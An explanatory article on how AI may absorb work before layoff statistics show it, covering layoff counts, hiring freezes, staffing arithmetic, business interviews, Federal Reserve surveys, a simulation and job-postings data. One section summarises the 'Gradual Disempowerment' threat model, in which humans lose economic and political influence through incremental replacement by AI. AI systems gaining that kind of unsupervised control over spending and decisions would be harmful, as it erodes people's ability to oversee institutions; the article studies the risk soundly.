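# Early signs that AI is taking over work inside organisations before layoffs show it

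## What are these early signs, and why not wait for the layoff figures?

Organisations can hand work to AI without dismissing anyone. For example, a firm whose software starts doing part of a clerk's work can choose not to hire another clerk. The early signs of this change appear in other records: job advertisements, payrolls, logs of how people use AI, software budgets, and the number of staff under each manager.

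Suppose a company has twelve people who process supplier invoices. They check each invoice against its order, chase any mismatches, and release the payment. The company buys an AI system that reads the invoices and does most of the matching. Over the next two years, three of the twelve leave for other jobs and one retires, and the manager replaces none of them. The remaining eight process as many invoices as the twelve did. A third of the posts have gone, but layoff figures won't include them because nobody was laid off.

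Matching one invoice to one order is a *task*. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Paying suppliers is a *function*, a continuing part of an organisation's work that includes many tasks and usually several jobs. *Absorption* means that AI starts doing work in a function that employees or contractors used to do, or that the organisation would otherwise have hired people to do. The second case matters because all four posts lost in the example are hires that never happened.

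AI absorbs functions rather than jobs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew, a trade publication for finance executives, in November 2026 that language models can replace single tasks but not entire roles. Even if he is right, the invoice team still shrinks, because the AI system took over some tasks from all twelve people and left only enough work for eight.

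A *leading indicator* is a measure that moves before the outcome does, by a lead time that can be checked. Building permits are the standard example, because they rise some months before the number of finished houses does. Layoffs are a poor leading indicator of absorption. If the invoice company ever lays people off, a third of the posts will already have gone.

### What the layoff sources count

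The American layoff figure that newspapers quote most often comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the employers' stated reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the November 2026 total at 75,321. Some of these cuts are planned over several years. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A plan like that enters the count years before most of the people leave, and the company can make some of the cuts through resignations and retirements. But the count includes only cuts that employers announce, so it misses changes such as an invoice team quietly shrinking from twelve people to eight.

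American law also requires some warning, but the thresholds are high. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a business with at least 100 employees must give its workers and the state 60 days' notice of a plant closing or a mass layoff. eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), the online text of the federal rules, defines a mass layoff as at least 50 people losing their jobs at one site within 30 days, if they make up at least 33% of the staff there. Once 500 people at the site lose their jobs, the percentage no longer matters. Part-timers don't count towards any of these numbers. A site with 1,000 full-time staff could therefore dismiss 300 of them in a month without giving notice, as long as it didn't shut a whole unit.

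US layoff-notice rules treat the shutdown of an "operating unit" as a plant closing if 50 or more people lose their jobs, and a distinct work function within a site can be such a unit. A company that abolished a sixty-person invoice department all at once would therefore have to give notice. The same company could shrink the department over five years through voluntary departures and retirements without giving notice, because the rules don't count these as an "employment loss". Contractors on another firm's payroll don't count as affected employees of the business where they work. The rules also don't cover ordinary federal, state and local government.

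The official monthly layoff figures come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs on a sample of about 21,000 establishments. It sorts all departures into three groups. Under BLS's *Data Definitions*, "layoffs and discharges" includes people whose jobs the employer eliminated, but also people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose season has ended. Resignations count as "quits", while retirements, deaths and transfers to other locations count as "other separations".

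If the invoice company were in the sample, JOLTS would record three quits and one other separation over two years, and these would look like any other quits and any other retirement. The empty posts wouldn't count as job openings, because the Bureau counts an opening only when the employer is actively recruiting from outside and the job could start within 30 days, and this employer isn't recruiting. Temporary agency staff and outside contractors are counted under the firm that employs them, so a company that ends a contract with an outside bookkeeping firm shows no change.

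In October 2026, employers laid off or discharged 1% of employees, a rate near historic lows, while 2.1% quit (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Because people quit about twice as often as employers dismiss them, an employer that wants fewer staff can often wait for people to leave.

Figures on unemployment claims are published sooner than any of these. People who lose a job through no fault of their own can claim unemployment insurance from their state, and the Labor Department publishes the number of new claims every week. People who resign or retire generally can't claim, and neither can most self-employed contractors. Graduates who haven't found a job usually have no earnings record to claim on. Some of the people the invoice company would have hired may well be claiming, but nothing in their claims would link them to a vacancy the company never opened.

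Even with lower thresholds and a box for the reason, layoff statistics would still count only layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, makes the same point about a tally by Goldman Sachs economists, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The tally doesn't include hiring freezes or teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman has also modelled AI's net effect on employment, using a method that doesn't depend on what companies choose to announce. As of June 2026, it estimated the drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

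### When employers blame AI

So far the trouble is that layoff figures miss absorption. They can also report it where there isn't any.

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which uses Challenger's figures. The total blamed on AI since 2023 is 214,218. The smaller figure of 112,713 that was circulating in mid-October covers only January to July 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). It was already about double the 54,836 for all of 2025.

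The monthly numbers vary enough to raise suspicion. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. It's hard to believe that AI was taking over work thirty times faster in May than in October, and then sped up more than sixteenfold in a few weeks. A few large companies choosing when to publish their plans, and what to put in the press release, would produce this pattern.

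Employers also have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI, and Challenger records the reasons they give without checking them. An executive sounds more forward-looking blaming a layoff on AI than on weak sales or careless hiring. Cappelli called some of the talk spin: "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." Another person interviewed by CFO Brew described a subtler case, in which a company cuts staff in one product area to free up money for another where it plans to use AI more heavily. AI is then a real cause of the layoff, but it hasn't absorbed any of the work or made anyone's skills redundant. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, made a similar point in April when he said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is."

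Announced job cuts of all kinds fell 41% in the first eleven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while those blamed on AI rose 160%. Employers may be giving a new reason for the same layoffs as before, or fewer, but these totals are weak evidence that relabelling explains nearly all of the rise. More than half of the overall drop came from government, where announced cuts fell 92%, to 23,794. Technology companies, which led the year's cuts, announced 16% more than in the same months of 2025.

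It is just as risky to infer from national labour data that AI is not replacing workers. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data show no sign of AI replacing workers en masse. That is evidence against mass replacement, but only weak evidence against anything smaller, because ordinary turnover is so large. US payrolls hold roughly 160 million jobs, so a layoff rate of 1% means about 1.6 million people a month. The cuts blamed on AI in 2026 average about 13,000 a month. Even if all of them took place and AI was the real reason for each, they would make up less than 1% of layoffs and discharges, too few to notice in the national rate.

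The count of layoffs attributed to AI can be wrong in both directions, and there's no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A company that hired too many people, sacks five hundred of them and mentions AI is counted even if AI has taken over none of their work, while the invoice company is left out even though AI has taken over work there. The count could double next year because it becomes fashionable to mention AI in press releases, or halve because employers have learned that blaming AI makes people angry, even if the amount of work passing to AI keeps rising at the same pace.

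### Why it might matter who does the work

Some AI safety researchers want to track job losses even as small as four invoice clerks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why. Most writing about AI disasters describes people misusing AI or an AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that, even without a seizure of power, humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small replacements of people by AI, each of them sensible for whoever made it.

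Their argument starts from the observation that markets and governments serve people tolerably well today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people in large part because they need them. Firms have to pay their workers, who spend that pay, so other firms make things that workers want. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate people and not push them too far. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. The authors suspect that we underrate this dependence because we have never seen an economy without it.

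If AI removes the need for human workers, money no longer goes mainly to them, and households have less spending with which to influence what the economy produces. Strikes lose their force when an employer can run without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to fear from its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a state that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on the people it governs. Where an institution already stands to gain from something that harms people, AI systems may pursue that gain more effectively than human staff would.

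These losses feed one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on that government just as it is ceasing to depend on them. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure even the basics of survival. The authors regard that as an existential catastrophe.

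Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. Workers have leverage because employers need them, which is about as well established as anything in labour history. The claim that a state will stop serving its citizens once it no longer needs their labour is a forecast, supported by analogies rather than measurements. The oil states are also a mixed precedent, because Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Norway had strong institutions before the oil came, which may explain this, but if so, the outcome depends on more than who does the work.

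*Gradual Disempowerment* makes two predictions that explain the interest in early signs. It predicts that prosperity will hide the change. In its milder scenario, "relative disempowerment", people stay well off and the economy booms while labour's share of GDP drifts towards zero, so growth figures alone would suggest success. It also predicts that firms will stop investing in people before AI can do the work, because training a clerk for a job that software may soon take seems wasteful. If this prediction of "anticipatory disinvestment" is right, firms could start hiring fewer beginners before AI takes over the work.

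The main objection is that looms, washing machines and calculators also took work away from people, and people on the whole ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or took over some narrow task, which left people free to move into more complex work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do that part as well. On this view, automation raised general welfare because production still needed people, and AI might remove that need.

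I take the crux to be whether enough work will remain that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

Cappelli doubts that AI will take over whole roles any time soon, because replacing people has to be cost-effective, and redesigning work around AI is messy and often expensive. But the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* applies even if the replacement is slow. The historical objection defeats it only if people can keep finding work, indefinitely, that AI can't do as well for the same money.

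"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people may not notice and stop AI's takeover of work, because the companies and governments that gain from each step will push the other way. To give people a better chance of noticing, it proposes several economic measures. The traditional one is labour's share of GDP. The paper would also track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the amount AI spends without human supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.

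Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate any of these measures, or how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Counting the eight remaining clerks, for example, doesn't show whether they still control the payment of suppliers. When four salaries disappeared from the invoice team, part of the money became the software vendor's revenue and part became the company's profit, and a statistician would have to trace both parts to calculate AI's share of GDP. Corporate decisions are no easier to count if a director signs whatever the AI system has drafted. Unsupervised spending looks easier to measure. If the system releases every payment under $1,000 without a clerk looking at it, the company can get an exact yearly total from its own ledger, but nobody outside the company can.

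## How can AI take over work without anyone being laid off?

The invoice company lost four posts because four people left and nobody replaced them. Employers have other ways of handing work to AI without dismissing staff, and they often use several at once. How long they can avoid layoffs depends mostly on how fast people leave and how fast the workload grows.

### Five ways to need fewer people

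The simplest way is not to replace people who leave, as the invoice company did. Hiring a replacement is called a *backfill*, and shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave is called *attrition*. The employer doesn't choose who leaves, so the vacancy may well be in a team where AI is no help.

When an organisation freezes hiring, it makes the same decision in advance for a whole department or grade. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, interviewed one business that had decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. AI has taken over part of the analysts' work and the executives another part, but the staff list shows only that no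 new analysts have joined.

Growth without new staff is harder to see because headcount doesn't fall. ServiceNow, a business software company, told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people". Anthropic tripled in size over a year, but about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Those figures come from 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the company's study of its own workforce. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. An *avoided hire*, a position that an employer would have created or refilled without AI, leaves no record unless someone wrote down the original plan.

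Employers can also end contracts with freelancers and outside suppliers. A finance company in Anthropic's interviews cut more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. Another firm dropped its overseas design agency because AI was faster, better and cheaper. The client lays nobody off, but its supplier may have to. Suppose an outsourcing firm with 1,000 staff loses a client that accounted for 30% of its work, so it needs only 700 people. If 15% of its staff leave that year, it still has 850 and must dismiss 150. It would accurately attribute those layoffs to a lost contract, and they might happen in a different country from the AI system that caused them. Records of what companies spend on freelancers show some of these cuts to outside work.

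Finally, an organisation can move money from payroll to software. When a post is empty, a department head with a fixed budget can spend the salary on AI. AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so customers pay more as they hand over more work. The chief operating officer of one start-up told Anthropic that the company spends 90% of its operating budget on tokens and 10% on people. Usually the post has already gone when the money moves. But a finance director can also cancel next year's vacancies to pay for AI, in which case hiring falls before AI has taken over any of the work.

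### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose a team of 1,000 people loses 15% of its staff a year and its workload grows by 5%. Without AI, it needs 1,050 people at the end of the year but has only 850 left, so it hires 200.

Now suppose AI takes over 12% of the work. The team needs 88% of 1,050, which is 924 people. It has 850, so it hires 74. Nobody is laid off, but the team has avoided 126 hires. Of these, 76 would have replaced people who left, and 50 would have filled new posts to handle the growth.

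Headcount has fallen by 7.6%, but hiring has fallen by 63%. Hiring has fallen further because the team makes the whole adjustment by recruiting fewer people, and a year's recruits are a small fraction of the staff. Each percentage point of the team's work that AI absorbs removes about ten of the 200 hires. This is the main reason to look for signs of absorption in hiring records before looking at headcount.

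The point at which layoffs begin follows from the same sum. Call the share of staff who leave in a year q, the growth in workload g, and the share of the work that AI absorbs a. For every person at the start of the year, the team needs (1 + g)(1 − a) people at the end and has 1 − q left. Layoffs begin when the number needed falls below the number left. Setting the two equal and solving for a gives:

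a = 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + g)

If 15% of a team leaves in a year and its workload grows by 5%, AI can take over 1 − 0.85/1.05, or 19%, of the team's work that year before the employer has to dismiss anyone. This threshold is the same for a team of 100 people as for one of 10,000.

| Yearly departures | Growth in workload | Hires without AI | Hires if AI absorbs 12% | Layoffs if AI absorbs 12% | Layoffs begin at |
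|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 200 | 74 | 0 | 19.0% |
| 15% | 15% | 300 | 162 | 0 | 26.1% |
| 15% | −5% | 100 | 0 | 14 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 100 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |

The bottom row matters most. People seldom resign without another job to go to, so fewer leave when employers in general stop hiring. If departures drop from 15% to 5%, the threshold falls to 9.5%. The team still needs 924 people, but now 950 remain, so the same 12% leads to 26 layoffs even though AI hasn't improved. Each employer that freezes hiring to avoid layoffs removes vacancies that other employers' staff would have left for, so hiring freezes work less well once most firms use them. Layoffs could then rise quite suddenly, and people could easily mistake the rise for a jump in what AI can do.

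Whether layoffs are needed depends on how fast AI takes over work as well as how much it takes over. If AI absorbed a third of the team's work within one year, the team would need 700 people and have 850, so it would have to lay off 150. If AI absorbed the same share over two years, with the same annual rates of departure and growth, no layoffs would be needed, because the team would need 735 people by the end and only about 722 of the original staff would remain.

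The calculation also assumes that people can move to where the work is. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work in a 200-person payments unit and none elsewhere. That is only 8% of the whole team's work, well under the threshold, but the unit needs 126 people and has 170 left, a surplus of 44. The rest of the team is recruiting 160 people that year, so the employer can avoid layoffs by retraining the 44. If it can't or won't retrain them, it will lay people off in the payments unit while recruiting elsewhere in the team.

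### What Anthropic's customers described

For *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Anthropic's economists held 66 anonymous interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that they chose the businesses for range and didn't try to make them representative. The group included AI start-ups, century-old firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers.

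Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Neely reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), adds that nine companies had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Only two had cut jobs because of automation and laid off the people in them, while five had dismissed employees who flatly refused to use AI. The six start-ups that gave an estimate thought they would need, on average, four times as many staff without AI. By that estimate, AI does 75% of the work. But these firms never employed the larger staff,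 and without AI they might have attempted less.

One case shows that a company can plan to cut hiring well before AI has taken over the work. The company introduced an AI tool to check documents against its approval rules, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. According to Neely, the company did cut its planned hiring. The Chinese account presents the cut as a hope and describes the obstacles. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Staff saw no reason to accept twice the workload for the same pay, and managers were considering gift cards as an incentive.

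Doubling reviewers' output would cut that company's hiring by more than 90% without layoffs only if its workload grew by roughly 70% to 90% in the year, assuming 15% of reviewers leave annually. With slower growth, the plan would have left it with more reviewers than it needed.

Sometimes AI takes over work but the staffing plan doesn't change, because employees keep the time they save. One executive in the interviews found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private-equity manager suspected that people at companies in his portfolio were working half days. Among the uses of AI whose benefits interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and only 1% gave employees more rest, but employees who hide their spare time are unlikely to tell an interviewer about it. When one of these employees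 resigns, the manager may discover that the team doesn't need a replacement. Hiring records would then show the change only from the resignation, perhaps a year after AI took over the work.

These interviews are good evidence that the routes exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Anthropic sells the product and chose the interviewees from among its own customers, which excludes companies that tried AI and gave up on it. Managers may also overstate the benefits of something they decided to buy. Both Anthropic and its customers probably have an incentive to understate layoffs, since neither gains from a story about sacked staff. The "two-thirds are hiring less" figure is a share of companies, so a firm that left one vacancy open counts as much as one that cancelled two hundred.

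### What the Federal Reserve surveys found

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in its region about AI every August since 2024. The bank doesn't sell AI, and it also surveys firms that don't use it, so its survey avoids two of the problems with Anthropic's interviews. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms now use AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Of the service firms using AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the past six months. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and about 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained staff. Among manufacturers using AI, none reported layoffs or extra hiring, and a few had hired fewer people.

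The layoff figures in the two sources are nearly the same, since two companies out of 58 is a little over 3%. But 15% of firms cut back on hiring in one source, compared with two-thirds in the other. Much of this gap may come from how heavily the firms use AI. Three-quarters of the New York service firms called their AI investment minimal to modest, and at the median AI-using service firm only 17% of workers used it. The New York question also covered just six months.

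Even light use of AI could reduce hiring if a firm pooled the time saved. Suppose 17% of the 1,000-person team used AI, and it did a quarter of each user's work. That would be about 4% of the team's work, enough to cut the year's hires from 200 to about 155. But the time saved is spread across 170 people who each still have three-quarters of their work to do, so the employer can't skip a hire until someone rearranges their duties.

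The 15% and the 13% are shares of firms, and the survey doesn't report how many people each firm hired or didn't hire, so the two figures don't show whether the extra hiring made up for the hiring that didn't happen. The people hired probably also differ from those who weren't, because the firms that added staff did so to get help using AI, and an unemployed invoice clerk gains little from a vacancy for an AI specialist.

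Firms have so far been poor at forecasting their own AI layoffs. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) found that very few businesses had laid anyone off because of AI, just 1% of service firms according to Fortune (2025), but 13% expected to do so within six months. A year later, 4% reported having done so in the preceding six months. The two periods don't quite overlap, so some of the predicted layoffs could have happened in between, but the gap suggests that managers expected AI to let them cut staff faster than it did. Their hiring forecasts were closer. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the service firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people. Later, 15% of AI users said they had.

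Campus Technology also cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers. That question is broader than the New York one, because an employer can need fewer workers and still keep all its staff. Even so, the Dallas figure is close to the 12% of AI-using service firms in New York that had hired fewer people that year.

All these answers depend on managers knowing how many people they would have hired without AI. A manager whose sales are weak may say a job went unfilled because of AI when it would have stayed empty anyway. Researchers can avoid relying on the manager's guess by comparing firms that adopted a particular tool, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, with similar firms that didn't.

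### Why employers would rather wait

Leaving a post empty saves money from the day its holder leaves, without the immediate severance pay and legal fees of a layoff. It is also easier to undo. If the AI system makes expensive mistakes, the employer can advertise the job again, whereas dismissed staff may have gone elsewhere or may not want to return. Neely adds that a hiring freeze is politically easier too, because it needs no announcement or consultation and nobody is in a position to object.

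Morale matters because a company often needs experts to help automate their own work by writing the instructions, designing the process and judging the results. One employee told Anthropic's interviewers that helping with such a project would be like building their own coffin. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters had impressed two partners at the firm refused to tell anyone how he wrote them. An employer that dismisses the first people whose work it automates can expect less help from the next group, so a promise of no layoffs may help AI take over work faster.

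The law often gives employers another reason to reduce staff without layoffs. American notice rules cover large layoffs but not voluntary departures, as the invoice company's case showed. Chinese rulings in 2026 held that adopting AI is not in itself lawful grounds for dismissing an employee. China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to end a contract when a major change in objective circumstances has made it impossible to carry out, but the rulings treated introducing AI as the employer's own business decision, which doesn't count as such a change. An employer who loses a case like this can still leave the post empty when the employee resigns, and a graduate who would have applied for it has no contract and so lacks this protection.

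A company that waits for people to leave instead of laying them off may first lose those with the best offers elsewhere, and if it stops hiring beginners, it will run short of experienced staff later. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews now has junior lawyers review AI drafts alongside senior ones, because the juniors no longer learn by writing the drafts themselves.

### When waiting costs too much

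How long an employer is willing to wait for staff to leave also depends on the price of AI. If 15% of staff leave each year, a given post takes nearly seven years on average to fall vacant. Suppose severance and other dismissal costs come to three months' pay. The savings from dismissing the employee cover those costs in ten months if AI does the job for 70% of the wage, and in less than four months if it does the job for 10%.

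Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, builds this trade-off into a simulation of a labour market and finds that layoffs can do more damage than reduced hiring. The model has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems enter the market as workers. In each period, some jobs end, firms decide whether to add or cut positions, and people and AI systems apply for the openings. People take time to find vacancies and send one application for each vacancy they find, while every unplaced AI system applies to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job.

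A firm then dismisses a human worker if a capable AI system is available and the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. In the main version, firing costs two periods' wages. If the AI costs 70% of the wage, the firm saves 0.3 of a wage per period, or 3.6 over the 12, so it dismisses the worker. At 90% it would save only 1.2, so it keeps the worker. The firm breaks even when the AI costs about 83% of the wage.

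When AI cost 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points and 12.2 fewer people had jobs at the end, averaged over 30 runs. To separate the causes, Fofanah raised the firing cost until dismissals stopped. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, because it filled openings that humans would otherwise have taken. Allowing dismissals accounted for the other 7.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and all but about four were working again by the end, but during their search they competed with everyone else looking for work for openings that AI could also fill.

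So in this version of the model, a rule against dismissing people, like the one in the Chinese rulings, would prevent more than half of the job losses, but jobs would still be lost through reduced hiring.

The result depends heavily on the settings, including how much more customers buy when prices fall (the *elasticity of demand*). In the main version this is 2, so a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. When Fofanah lowered it to 1.5, total losses rose to 21.6 jobs, 13.0 from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs. At 8, firms expanded so much that the loss nearly vanished. Cheaper AI also displaced fewer people overall, because it led firms to expand more. When AI cost exactly as much as a human, firms laid off nobody, but they grew less and still filled many openings with AI, so 27.7 fewer people had jobs.

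Fofanah calls the parameters stylised and doesn't offer them as estimates for any real economy. Wages in the model can't fall, and the lowest AI price tested was 70% of the wage, far above what AI costs for many tasks it already does well. The AI workers begin arriving at a set point partway through each run, and unemployment in that first period was already 8.3 points higher than it would have been without them. That is close to the worst case for attrition, which reduces staff gradually. An employer whose AI gets a little better each quarter has a much better chance of reducing staff through departures as AI takes over their work, provided they still have other jobs to leave for.

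## Do job postings give an early warning?

When the invoice company decides not to replace a clerk, the only sign outsiders could find is the absence of a job advert. Adverts are public, and researchers can get them within days without asking the employer. They should also fall more sharply than headcount. In the 1,000-person team whose AI took over 12% of the work, headcount fell by 7.6% but hiring fell by 63%, and adverts would fall by about as much as hiring if the team placed one for each hire. In practice, employers often place more or fewer than that, and they also cut back on adverts for reasons unrelated to AI.

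### How adverts become data

The analytics firm Lightcast automatically collects adverts from job boards and company career pages, and has drawn on over 220,000 sources, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. The same job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast compares title, employer and location, and treats a match within 60 days of the first advert as a duplicate. It discards up to 80% of the adverts it collects. Even so, a job advertised on different sites every day for a year would be counted about six times.

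Lightcast uses software to assign each posting to an occupation, applying hand-written rules first and a machine-learning model where no rule fits. It reruns this process over its entire archive every month, so last year's figures can change. Anyone testing whether postings would have given a warning in time needs the figures that were available at the time.

An *open* or *active* posting is still online, while a *new* posting first appeared during the period being measured. An employer that posts 100 jobs a month and leaves each up for a month has about 100 open at any time. If it cuts back to 80 a month but leaves each up for a week longer, it still has about 100 open, so the open count doesn't show the 20% fall in recruiting. This happens in practice, because the time from posting to hire has lengthened as the US labour market has loosened, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research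 arm of the job site Indeed. New postings are the better early sign, but they vary more from month to month. In October 2025, new US listings rose 4.1% from the month before while active ones rose 0.1%, according to LinkUp's *October 2025 Jobs Recap* (2025).

LinkUp, another data seller, collects adverts only from employers' own websites. This avoids most duplicates and stale adverts, but about 15% of public companies post no jobs on their own site, according to the financial data company FactSet. Indeed combines adverts that employers give it directly with others it gathers from across the internet. Its method for removing duplicates is meant to help job seekers, and Indeed Hiring Lab warns that it doesn't produce an exact count of available jobs. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, can compare adverts with hires because it also holds over 100 million online career profiles. Its *Revelio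 Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains that the company counts any advert live at any point in the month, so its totals are well above the official count of job openings.

| Provider | Where the adverts come from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Career pages, job boards and aggregators worldwide | About 36 hours for sites it reads daily, up to 14 days for some adverts |
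| Indeed Hiring Lab | Adverts placed on Indeed or gathered from other sites | Daily figures, refreshed weekly |
| LinkUp | The websites of about 86,000 employers in 195 countries | Updated nightly |
| Revelio Labs | Career pages, job boards and staffing firms | Monthly, the day before the official figures |

### The New York Fed's test

In the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa used Lightcast's data to test whether AI has reduced job adverts. They compared occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Their measure comes from Anthropic and scores each task on whether AI could mostly complete it, whether it appears in a sample of real AI use, and whether people in that sample hand it over to the AI instead of working on it with the AI. The task scores, weighted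 by the time workers spend on each task, give every occupation a score from 0 to 1. Four in ten workers are in occupations that score zero, and fewer than one in ten are in those that score 0.4 or more. The economists counted occupations scoring 0.2 or more as highly exposed, and other cut-offs gave similar results.

Their method, an *event study*, compares two groups before and after a known date, in this case the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In symbols, the comparison amounts to:

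log(postings in occupation o, quarter t) = a(o) + b(t) + g(t) × H(o) + error

Here a(o) accounts for some occupations always having more adverts than others, and b(t) for the whole economy hiring more in some quarters. H(o) is 1 for highly exposed occupations and 0 for the rest. The main result is g(t), which measures how much the gap between the two groups has changed since the third quarter of 2022, when it is set to zero. If adverts had since fallen 20% for exposed jobs and 10% for all others, g would be about −0.12, meaning 11% fewer adverts for exposed jobs than if they had moved with the rest.

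The gap began to open before 2022, with no clear extra break afterwards. If AI had caused the fall, the gap should have stayed near zero until ChatGPT appeared and then opened. The gap also stopped widening after 2023, just as companies were adopting AI in larger numbers.

The economists then compared junior with senior adverts inside the highly exposed occupations. The difference fluctuated without a trend, so junior jobs didn't lose more adverts than senior ones. They concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but isn't the main cause.

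I find this convincing evidence that ChatGPT didn't start the decline, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. The gap between the two groups was already widening, so the method can't show how it would have changed without AI. The chart would look the same if AI had stopped adverts for exposed jobs from recovering after 2023. The comparison also stops in 2025.

The result for beginners depends on how adverts are labelled. Lightcast labels an advert junior or senior only when its wording makes the level clear. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) sampled 9.4 million Lightcast adverts, and 87% of them had neither label. If a company advertises its graduate jobs simply as "analyst", they are probably left out of the junior-senior comparison. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* has the same problem. It reports a 70% fall in entry-level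 listings since 2022, but even at the peak, just over 60,000 of about 9 million listings were tagged entry-level.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that most of the fall in postings since October 2022 was at junior levels. It counts the lowest two of seven seniority levels as junior, and uses Revelio's own exposure score to compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Any of these choices could explain why it disagrees with the New York Fed. Payroll records are consistent with Revelio's result. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a 16% relative fall in employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25. But Revelio's gap between the most and least exposed occupations went from −40% in July 2026 to −29% in September, and AI's effect on hiring is unlikely to have shrunk by a quarter in two months.

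### Interest rates and remote work

Adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that the timing is no coincidence. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which suffer when interest rates rise, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Adverts for the exposed jobs also fell further than others in the early 2020 slowdown, when generative AI can't have been the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in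 it not being blamed for unemployment, but anyone with Lightcast's data can check the dates.

Sweden offers a second test, because its central bank raised rates in April 2022. Researchers writing in ProMarket analysed every advert on the public employment service's website and found little evidence that ChatGPT explains the decline in postings there.

In Britain, changes in job adverts for AI-exposed occupations may partly reflect changes in remote work. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the number of adverts for these occupations was already changing before ChatGPT. It also found that exposure is hard to distinguish from how easily people can do a job at home, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two. If employers cut back on remote jobs after the pandemic, exposed occupations would lose adverts even if AI had no effect.

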